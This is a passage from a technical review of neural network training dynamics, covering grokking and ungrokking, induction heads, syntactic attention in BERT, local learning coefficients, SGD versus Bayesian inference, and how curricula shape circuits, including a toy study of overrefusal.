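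On this account, grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one general and one memorised. Each table's strength was the product of two trainable weights, which grows slowly if it starts small, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was efficient but slow to grow. When the general table was less efficient than the memorised one, the test loss never fell, and when both tables could grow equally fast, the test loss fell without a delay.

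Efficiency also depends on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, whereas a general circuit already handles it. Suppose memorising adds one unit of weight penalty per 100 examples, while the general circuit's penalty is always 15 units. Memorising then has the lower penalty only below 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the *critical dataset size*.

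One test of this idea compared networks trained on random answers, which a network can only memorise, with networks that used almost only the general algorithm. With more training data, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the general networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds.

The account is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although grokking is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also tends to favour efficient circuits. They leave open why general circuits take longer to learn.

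### Ungrokking

If efficiency determines which circuit a network ends up with, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if its data set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they had the general algorithm, then continued training on a small subset. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but below a certain subset size test accuracy fell sharply, to almost zero for the smallest subsets. The threshold hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also occurred on many other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

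This is strong evidence that early circuits do not always survive. These networks lost a finished general circuit even though it answered every remaining example correctly and training added no new examples that could have overwritten it. The final data and the weight penalty outweighed the effect of earlier training, much as the penalty did in the two-cue network.

However, the override is incomplete. Networks that had once generalised still reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues point to a network trained from scratch that reached 0.7 with about 2,000. They conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple, because the starting point affects which circuits a network finds.

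Part of that gap may be due to unfinished training, since the time needed to grok rises extremely steeply as the data set shrinks. Networks trained from scratch also had higher training losses than networks that had once generalised, so they had not found the best available solution. With more time they might have caught up, in which case a network's history would affect only how fast it reaches the efficient circuit.

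Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits can coexist, and the network generalises only partly. Varma and colleagues looked for this *semi-grokking* in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples. At least six ended with a clear but partial improvement in test accuracy. Others paused at an intermediate accuracy before generalising fully. One stayed at a test accuracy of about 0.55 for 10 million epochs, then rose to 1, perhaps because the network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

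### Which frequencies survive

The general algorithm works with many sets of frequencies, and the set a network uses depends on its starting weights. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied small networks whose random initial embeddings contained traces of every frequency. After training, only three to five remained. When the researchers kept only one frequency, the network could not do the task. Its loss was still high with two frequencies and close to zero with three.

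Ding and colleagues trained networks from ten starting embeddings, with 50 runs for each, varying the other random weights and the split of the data. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the starting strength of one frequency. It survived in nearly every run when it was much stronger than the others, and rarely when it was much weaker, so starting strength has a causal effect on survival. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this process for two-layer networks and calls it a lottery ticket mechanism.

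The outcome of a single run is harder to predict. Some networks revived frequencies that had started at almost zero. Ding and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether each frequency would survive, based on its initial strength and growth, and it was right 83.8 per cent of the time. But with *P* = 59, for example, about 25 of the 29 possible frequencies die out. Unless the researchers balanced the numbers of surviving and dying frequencies, predicting that every frequency dies would have done about as well.

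In this task, chance at the start of training permanently affects the features a network learns but has almost no effect on its algorithm. Two networks with different frequencies give the same answers by the same algorithm. But if they share no frequency, the CKA similarity between their embeddings is 0, because sines and cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all *P* numbers. If each network's five frequencies were drawn at random from 56, two networks would share none about 61 per cent of the time.

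### How many neurons carry the algorithm

The number of neurons in the circuit depends much less on history. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add with *P* = 31 and measured the weights leading out of each neuron in the first hidden layer. If *a*ⱼ is the size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ *a*ⱼ)² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

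For example, four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as two. With a standard optimiser, the networks used about 154 of 256 neurons. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, the networks used about 254. All the networks learned the same kind of algorithm, though test accuracy was slightly lower with equal-sized gradients (97.6 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for the standard optimiser).

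Neurons drop out when their gradients are too small to maintain their weights against weight decay. When Sager and colleagues adjusted each neuron's weight decay to match its gradient, nearly all the neurons stayed in use.

Another experiment copied a network that had grokked in the standard way. One copy continued training as before, and its circuit stayed the same size. Another switched to equal gradients, and within 300 epochs its circuit spread from 60 to more than 95 per cent of the layer, while test accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. As with ungrokking, a later training condition overrode the effect of earlier training.

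The number of neurons in a circuit depends partly on the training procedure. In wider networks with equal test accuracy, pruning isolated a circuit of 33 to 98 neurons after standard training, but 138 to 229 after training with equal gradients. The mechanism also applies to language models. In one with 30 million parameters, balancing each neuron's weight decay reduced the share of nearly unused neurons from 24 to 1.3 per cent. But unused neurons can help with later learning. The standard networks learned subtraction in 640 epochs, while those that used nearly every neuron took 1,540.

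### What controls the length of the delay

Large starting weights tend to lengthen the delay between memorising and generalising. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's Omnigrok account holds that networks generalise only once their weights have shrunk to a suitable size. To test this, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the total size of the weights at different fixed levels throughout training. The weights did not have to reach any single level before the network could grok, but their size determined how long grokking took.

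How soon a network generalises depends on which connections it has, as well as on the size of its weights. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) applied the lottery ticket procedure to networks that had grokked, keeping the largest 40 per cent of the weights. When they retrained these smaller networks, test accuracy rose almost as soon as training accuracy did. A full network with its starting weights scaled down to the same total size took much longer, and so did networks pruned to the same extent by other methods before training. Connections selected before the original network had generalised didn't lead to full generalisation.

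In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took networks that had only memorised their training data, then searched for connections to remove, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. After 2,000 epochs, test accuracy averaged 92 per cent. A network that has memorised its data may therefore already contain most of what it needs to generalise. But choosing which of thousands of connections to keep is itself a powerful form of training, so the search may have built part of the solution.

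A good embedding can also remove most of the delay. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave networks four encodings of the numbers in modular addition. With a separate symbol for each number, or with a general-purpose text embedding from OpenAI, the networks grokked after a delay. With binary digits, test accuracy improved steadily. With sines and cosines, the networks learned the training pairs and generalised at the same time.

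Such an encoding is rarely available in advance, so Xu and colleagues obtained one from a smaller network. Their method, GrokTransfer, trains a small network until it starts to generalise, then uses its embedding to initialise a larger one. The small network can help even if it cannot fully solve the task. In one simple task, the points form four clusters, and the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. A network with three neurons can classify at most 75 per cent of the points correctly, because it would need a fourth neuron to cover all four clusters. But its neurons still pick out the two relevant inputs from tens of thousands of noisy ones. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a larger network initialised from these neurons generalises almost perfectly after a single training step.

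In one experiment on modular addition, researchers moved an embedding from a small network with 30 per cent test accuracy into an eight-layer transformer. Training both networks took about 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer without the transferred embedding. Embeddings taken before the small network had begun to generalise were much less useful.

Xu and colleagues doubt that large starting weights fully explain grokking, because the delay remained after they carefully tuned the weights' starting size. Their experiments measure speed, but the method might also have a lasting effect on what the larger network learns. If starting frequencies influence which ones survive, as Ding and colleagues found, the larger network may keep frequencies from the smaller one.

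A shorter delay before generalisation may also change how a network encodes the features it learns. Sager and colleagues cite a comparison by Manning-Coe and colleagues in which networks that grokked and networks that generalised at once learned the same features but differed in how efficiently they encoded them.

### Grokking in language model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise a small data set first. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay between memorisation and generalisation in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints from a single training run and had to redefine both terms. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. They measured generalisation by accuracy on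 test questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, after light extra training to follow instructions.

The model grokked different groups of texts at different times. It memorised some groups earlier than others, and its accuracy on related questions rose some time after it had memorised each group. This delay tended to be longer for texts that it memorised later.

The evidence for sudden jumps is weak. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so each group's accuracy is bound to jump at that checkpoint, even if the model as a whole improves steadily. Their definition of memorising is also much looser than the one used in studies of modular addition. As they acknowledge, a model can have a low loss on a text it has not yet seen, which would have counted as generalisation in earlier studies.

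OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model sent similar texts through increasingly similar sequences of experts, which suggests that it was still reorganising itself. This similarity closely followed test accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.92 in every subject, whereas the training loss did not. But two quantities that both change steadily over a few checkpoints will usually be highly correlated, so this doesn't show that the new routes caused the improvement.

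Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect less sudden changes in language models. The sharp jump in modular addition depends on having one group of circuits that is efficient but learned slowly and another that is inefficient but learned quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Some may replace others during training without a visible jump in overall performance. Ungrokking would test the theory more directly, but it requires further training of a language model on fewer and fewer examples of one skill, and Li and colleagues only followed an ordinary training run.

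## Sudden transitions and stages in transformers

Like the small networks that grok, language models trained on ordinary text change abruptly. The change comes early in training, and researchers have linked it to one kind of circuit.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the first paragraph of Harry Potter as an example. The paper's models read "Dursleys" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears for the second time, the head attends to the "leys" that followed the first "urs" and makes "leys" more likely as the next token. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones.

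The circuit needs two heads in different layers. First, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "leys" also records that "urs" came before. In a later layer, the induction head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token there. An ordinary transformer with one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the first one's output.

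Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Some predictions got worse after the change. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appears in one passage, the models predict "Mrs Dursley", the name used earlier in the passage.

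The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make many circuits possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore made induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can attend to. In their "smeared key" design, each key is mixed with the one before it:

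new *k*ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. Each key can then include information about the preceding token without relying on an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. In large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is mostly correlational.

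The smeared keys remain after training, so this experiment changes the finished model as well as its training history. It shows what the circuit needs, but not whether a temporary change during training would have a lasting effect.

Context length also affects when induction heads emerge. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. They also proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of weight space, and found that only three of these account for the induction head's emergence.

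### How gradual learning can look sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked why the circuit appears so abruptly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences that contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels were reassigned at random in every sequence, so memorising them was useless. For a long time the models only guessed between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss fell quickly to almost zero.

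To separate the parts of the circuit, the researchers used *clamping*. From the start of training, they fixed some activations at the values that a perfect sub-circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest. When they supplied only the attention pattern of a previous-token head, the sudden drop remained much the same. When they also supplied that head's output, the drop took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning.

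They concluded that three sub-circuits interact. One passes on information about the previous token, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. The network learns each one fairly smoothly if the other two are already in place.

A product of three numbers behaves in the same way. Suppose a network's output is *abc*, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

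d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

and similar equations for *b* and *c*. If all three start at 0.1, each grows slowly because the other two are small. The product reaches 10 per cent of its target at about time 8 and 90 per cent at about time 10. But if *b* and *c* are clamped at 1, *a* rises steadily without a plateau and passes 0.9 at time 2.2. The plateau has the same cause as the one in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, with three factors instead of two.

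Clamping therefore explains the sharp drop, but it doesn't show that one sub-circuit has to form before the others. It also explains some differences in timing. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, and copying took longer when it had more labels.

In the experiments, one of the eight heads in the second layer became much stronger than the others. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active at a time. Every head could learn the task alone, but the one that had dominated learned it fastest. The random starting weights seem to have given it a lead, although the other heads did not emerge in the order that their speeds alone would have predicted. The full network was also highly redundant, and still got about 98 per cent of answers right without its strongest head.

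### Suppressing syntactic attention for a while

Researchers can test whether a transition has lasting effects by blocking it temporarily and then restoring the normal objective. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's heads begin to attend from a word to its grammatical partners, for example from a noun to its adjective. The researchers call this *syntactic attention structure*. In ordinary runs, it appeared abruptly at the start of a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

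Chen and colleagues controlled this structure by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × Σ *γ*(*i*, *j*)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically connected words, and *γ*(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight that any head places between words *i* and *j*, summed over both directions. A positive *λ* suppresses syntactic attention, a negative *λ* encourages it, and a zero *λ* restores the ordinary objective. They trained three seeds for each setting and tested grammar on pairs of sentences, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

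| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention made the model worse at grammar, which suggests that the model needs this attention, or something closely tied to it, to learn grammar well. Comparing finished models would not have revealed this, because the amount of syntactic attention was unrelated to grammar scores across 25 BERT models with different seeds.

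The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it ended. While the penalty was on, the models went through a different transition at about 6,000 steps and learned a strategy that seems to rely more on distant words. Lifting the penalty at 3,000 steps, before this transition, made syntactic attention appear sooner and more strongly than usual. Lifting it during the transition produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it much later did less damage, but the sudden rise in syntactic attention no longer occurred.

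Models released later also had less time to train normally, so Chen and colleagues compared all the models again at exactly 50,000 steps after release. The pattern was the same. But as with the blurred images, the late-released models performed worse, so these comparisons don't show that equally good networks can differ. They also don't settle whether the models would have recovered with longer training.

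The models released at 3,000 steps are a better test, because after 300,000 steps they had the same loss as ordinary ones. By then, measured by CKA, their activations were about as similar to those of ordinary models as the activations of two ordinary models with different seeds are to each other. Their outputs still differed more. The *total variation distance* between their outputs and those of ordinary models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, levelled off above the distance between two ordinary models.

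A penalty applied for 1 per cent of the run therefore seems to have changed the model's predictions until at least the end of the experiment. The study is one of the few to change the objective partway, restore it and compare the result with a seed baseline. But it used only three seeds, and the briefly suppressed models might simply vary more among themselves, which would also raise their average distance from ordinary models. Measuring the distance between pairs of suppressed models would test this.

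### Circuits that change role

Some structures appear suddenly and later disappear or change function. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) returns to the task with handwritten characters but keeps each character's label fixed throughout training, so a model can solve the task either by reading the label from the context or by remembering it.

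The models first learned to use the context, then switched to a mixed strategy in which they remembered each character's label but needed that label to appear in the sequence. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences. A model that uses the context gives the swapped label, while one that uses the mixed strategy gives the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from the first to the second.

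The induction heads in the second layer persisted through this change. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with its final version, the models behaved almost as before, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the model's strategy stopped changing. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, and this changed the function of the same second-layer heads.

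One layer is enough to learn the mixed strategy, yet the finished network relied heavily on both layers. Cutting the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This dependence could be left over from the earlier strategy. But Singh and colleagues also found that in-context learning emerged only with the help of the slowly developing mixed strategy, so the connections may have served both strategies from the start. One could test this with a two-layer network that learns the mixed strategy without ever using the earlier one.

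In-context learning persisted when the final image in each sequence was identical to one of the earlier examples, rather than a different drawing of the same character. The strategy that lasts therefore depends on both the data and which strategy the network learned first.

Heads in language models can change role too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving a word's opposite. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it helped the model answer correctly.

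In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads started as strong induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. Some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so not every head needs to go through an induction stage. The heads that seem to change might instead perform both functions throughout, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied.

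Yin and Steinhardt also questioned how much induction heads matter in finished models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function vector heads hurt performance on tasks demonstrated in the prompt about as little as removing random heads. The difference from Olsson and colleagues' findings is partly due to what was measured. Olsson and colleagues measured the gap in loss between early and late tokens, and in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing induction heads affected that gap more than removing function vector heads did. The effect also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to guessing on artificial token sequences.

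### The local learning coefficient

The researchers in these studies knew which circuit to look for. Researchers in *developmental interpretability*, which tries to understand networks by studying how their structure forms, also look for ways to detect changes without knowing the circuit in advance. One approach uses *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, to measure how complex a solution is.

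The main quantity is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). Take a solution *w*\* with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of that minimum. As *ε* shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* *ε*^*λ*

where *c* is a constant and *λ* is the LLC. (The full formula can also include a power of log(1/*ε*), which changes more slowly.)

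For a single weight with loss *L* = *w*², the loss is at most *ε* when *w* lies between −√*ε* and √*ε*. The volume is therefore 2*ε*^(1/2), and the LLC is 1/2. For *L* = *w*⁴, the range is from −*ε*^(1/4) to *ε*^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Halving *ε* leaves 71 per cent of the volume in the first case and 84 per cent in the second. The second solution is simpler in the sense that the weight needs less precision to give a low loss.

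The LLC does not depend on how steep the valley is. With *L* = 100*w*², the volume is ten times smaller than with *w*², but it shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for different weights, their contributions to the LLC add up, and a weight that has no effect contributes nothing. In the two-cue network, only the sum of the weights affects the loss, so the LLC is 1/2 at every solution and can't distinguish a network that uses the first cue from one that uses the second.

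### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference, which starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it according to how well each setting fits the data. The result is the *posterior*. To compare the posterior probability of two regions of weight space, one can compare their *free energy*, which for *n* examples is approximately

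*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *L* is the average loss of the best solution in the region. A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy matters more as the data set grows.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the posterior favours the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so the posterior favours the complex one. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples, and near that point a small increase in data can move almost all the probability from the simple solution to the complex one. Marty and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their account of when networks stop relying on a shortcut.

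### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints of two small transformers. Because volumes in millions of dimensions are impossible to calculate directly, they repeatedly disturbed the weights at random while pulling them back towards the checkpoint and towards low loss. The less the loss rises on average, the lower the estimated LLC.

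They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for changes in the network. For a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, they found these stages:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which tokens tend to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and uses their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
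| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning appear |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to use the same directions of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably.

The other transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them. Later it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. At the same time, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales activations, fell to zero. Both transformers went through similar stages when trained with other random seeds.

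The LLC rose in some stages but fell while the language model's previous-token heads were developing and in the later stages of the other transformer. A lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, so the theory allows such simplification but doesn't explain its timing. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which networks become more complex step by step, doesn't explain it either. Hoogland and colleagues found that the stages coincide with changes in the LLC, but they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other.

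So far, researchers have used these methods to find stages in retrospect. Hoogland and colleagues can recognise a plateau only after the curve has begun to move again. Chen and colleagues located transitions by comparing the slope before and after each point. Neither method predicted during a run when a transition would occur, and nor did Nanda and colleagues' measures for grokking.

### Complexity head by head

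Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the method to individual heads of the same kind of language model. They varied only one head's weights and fixed the rest. The heads' LLC curves were similar at first but gradually separated. The researchers grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which had been identified independently.

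In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower LLCs than heads that memorised many common token combinations. Heads that memorised more combinations tended to have higher LLCs. This supports interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity.

Measuring the LLC on different kinds of text revealed further specialisation. Two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues removed each head and found that the one with the higher LLC on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. As in the Pythia models, some heads also changed role, helping to predict simple token combinations at step 8,500 but serving other functions by the end of training.

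The LLC values are uncertain. The estimation method assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. Wang and colleagues think the ranking of heads is more reliable than the values.

### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

The posterior depends on the prior, the network's architecture and the data, but not on the order of the data. If training sampled networks from the posterior, every schedule that ended with the same data and objective would produce the same distribution of networks, and any differences would be due to chance. Under this theory, training history can have a lasting effect only where training fails to sample from the posterior.

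Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) resembles a sampler in some conditions because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient, and this noise keeps the weights moving. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) says that SGD would act like a standard method of sampling from the posterior if the noise were equally strong in all directions and did not change during training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate moves to an optimum and then wanders around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits are distributed approximately like the posterior near that optimum. But training may still be unable to move between distant solutions, which it would often need to do to erase the effects of its history.

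The most direct test is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). The researchers trained standard networks many times until they made no errors on the training data, then compared how often training arrived at each function with that function's posterior probability. The two agreed well. A small number of functions had most of the probability, and SGD usually found one of them. Different optimisers caused only smaller deviations. The paper concludes that SGD isn't the main reason networks prefer simple functions that generalise.

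This is good evidence that ordinary training produces roughly the *functions* that Bayesian inference would predict. It is weaker evidence about representations, because networks that compute the same function by different circuits count as the same. It also doesn't rule out path dependence, as the two-cue network illustrates. If the prior and the random starting weights follow the same normal distribution around zero, ordinary runs of gradient descent reproduce exactly the posterior over the solutions that fit the data perfectly. But withholding the second cue at first still shifts the average *w*₁ from ½ to 1, and gradient noise can't undo this, because it never changes the difference between the weights. A test that used only ordinary runs would show perfect agreement with Bayesian inference and miss this effect of history.

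Some evidence comes from nonlinear networks. Hoogland and colleagues cite an earlier study of small autoencoders in which both Bayesian inference and SGD jumped between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. They say the general connection between Bayesian inference and SGD is still not understood.

Ungrokking fits the Bayesian account fairly well, since the final data largely override an earlier solution. The networks trained for too long on blurred images do not fit it, and neither do the BERT models whose penalty was removed late. Both had the same final objective as ordinary networks but stayed in worse solutions for the rest of the experiment. A process that sampled freely from the posterior should have left those solutions, though SGD might also have done so with much more time.

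## Presenting the same data in a different order

The result of Bayesian inference does not depend on the order of the data. Researchers can test whether the same is true of ordinary training by using a *curriculum*, a deliberate order or changing mixture of training data. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that a simple curriculum affected whether small transformers solved two tasks with one shared circuit or two partly separate ones.

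### Two conflicting copying tasks

Each training sequence contained four labelled examples and an unlabelled query. An example was a string of five symbols from a set of 50, followed by a label, as in "kqzbn:k". The label was the string's first symbol in *copy-first* sequences and its last symbol in *copy-last* sequences. The network, a two-layer transformer, had to infer the rule from the four examples alone and apply it to the query.

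The *balanced* schedule mixed the two tasks equally throughout training. The *imbalanced* schedule began with 90 per cent copy-last sequences, moved steadily between epochs 10 and 90 to an equal mixture, and kept it for another 30 epochs.

All 100 networks trained with the imbalanced schedule generalised to new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained with the balanced one did. The other 78 soon learned that the answer was either the first or the last symbol, but on new sequences they never got beyond guessing between the two. They kept improving on the 20,000 training sequences by memorising them. When the researchers drew new sequences for every epoch, which made memorisation impossible, 19 of 20 networks generalised with the imbalanced schedule and none of 20 with the balanced one.

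### One pathway or two

Bruijns and colleagues tested which components each task needed by using *ablation*, which means disabling a component and seeing what fails. They replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average over the test sequences, so it no longer carried information about the particular input.

| Schedule | Copy-first accuracy after ablation | Copy-last accuracy after ablation |
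|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |

The balanced networks got about half of each task right, as expected if they still copied one of the two symbols but no longer selected the correct one reliably. The imbalanced networks behaved as if they always copied the last symbol. Doing so gives the right answer to every copy-last query and to 2 per cent of copy-first queries, because the first and last symbols match by chance in one string out of 50. These networks seem to have kept the task they learned first as a default, and to use second-layer attention to override it when the examples show copy-first.

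Ablation shows what a task needs, but not which components carry the information about the rule. For that, the researchers used *activation patching*. They took a copy-first sequence and made an altered version in which the four examples had copy-last labels, while the query stayed the same. The network then gave the copy-last answer. Next they ran the altered version again, but replaced one component's activations with those from the original sequence. If the original answer returns, that component carries enough information about the rule to determine the answer. They measured the effect as

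recovery = (patched accuracy − altered accuracy) / (original accuracy − altered accuracy)

For copy-first in the imbalanced networks, accuracy was 99.6 per cent on the original sequences, 3.8 per cent on the altered ones, and 81.6 per cent after the researchers restored the second layer's attention keys. Restoring the keys therefore recovered 77.8 of the 95.8 percentage points lost, or 81 per cent.

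| Schedule | Restored component (second layer) | Copy-first recovery | Copy-last recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | Attention keys | 81% | 39% |
| Imbalanced | MLP input | 55% | 89% |
| Balanced | Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced | MLP input | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The balanced networks relied on the keys for both tasks. Plausibly, the last position always attends to the symbol marked for copying, and the keys mark either the first or the last symbol of the query. In the imbalanced networks, copy-first depended mostly on the keys and copy-last mostly on the MLP, but the two pathways overlapped considerably. The recoveries varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 20 to 37 percentage points. The circuits are therefore more separable than in the balanced networks, but not fully separate.

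Even so, the difference between schedules is much larger than the seed baseline. In the balanced networks, recovery through the MLP was close to zero for every seed. The difference also survived a short common relaxation, in which both groups trained on the same mixture for 30 epochs.

This comparison included only the 22 balanced networks that generalised. Leaving out the others keeps final performance equal, but the 22 may be unusual. With some other training settings, balanced networks generalised reliably, and a few developed specialised components. An imbalanced schedule therefore makes separable circuits much more likely but isn't required.

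### Training the networks to refuse one task

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a common side effect is that the models refuse harmless ones too, which is called *overrefusal*. Bruijns and colleagues imitated this by training each network to answer one of the two copying tasks with a special refusal symbol. The other task made up 10 per cent of the sequences and kept its normal answers.

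Early in this training, the balanced networks also refused many sequences from the task they were supposed to keep. The imbalanced networks rarely did, whichever task they learned to refuse. Patching the retrained networks showed that refusal mostly used the components that had performed the original tasks. If both tasks depend on the same keys, a change that produces refusals on one is likely to affect the other. But the balanced networks' accuracy on the kept task later recovered, so the shared circuit only delayed selective refusal.

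Across many training settings, networks with more specialised components overrefused less. The correlation was −0.70 for two-layer networks and −0.21 for four-layer networks, so specialisation accounts for about half of the variation in overrefusal in the smaller networks and about 4 per cent in the larger ones. This is a reason to doubt that the effect would be as strong in a language model.

### Order or amount of practice?

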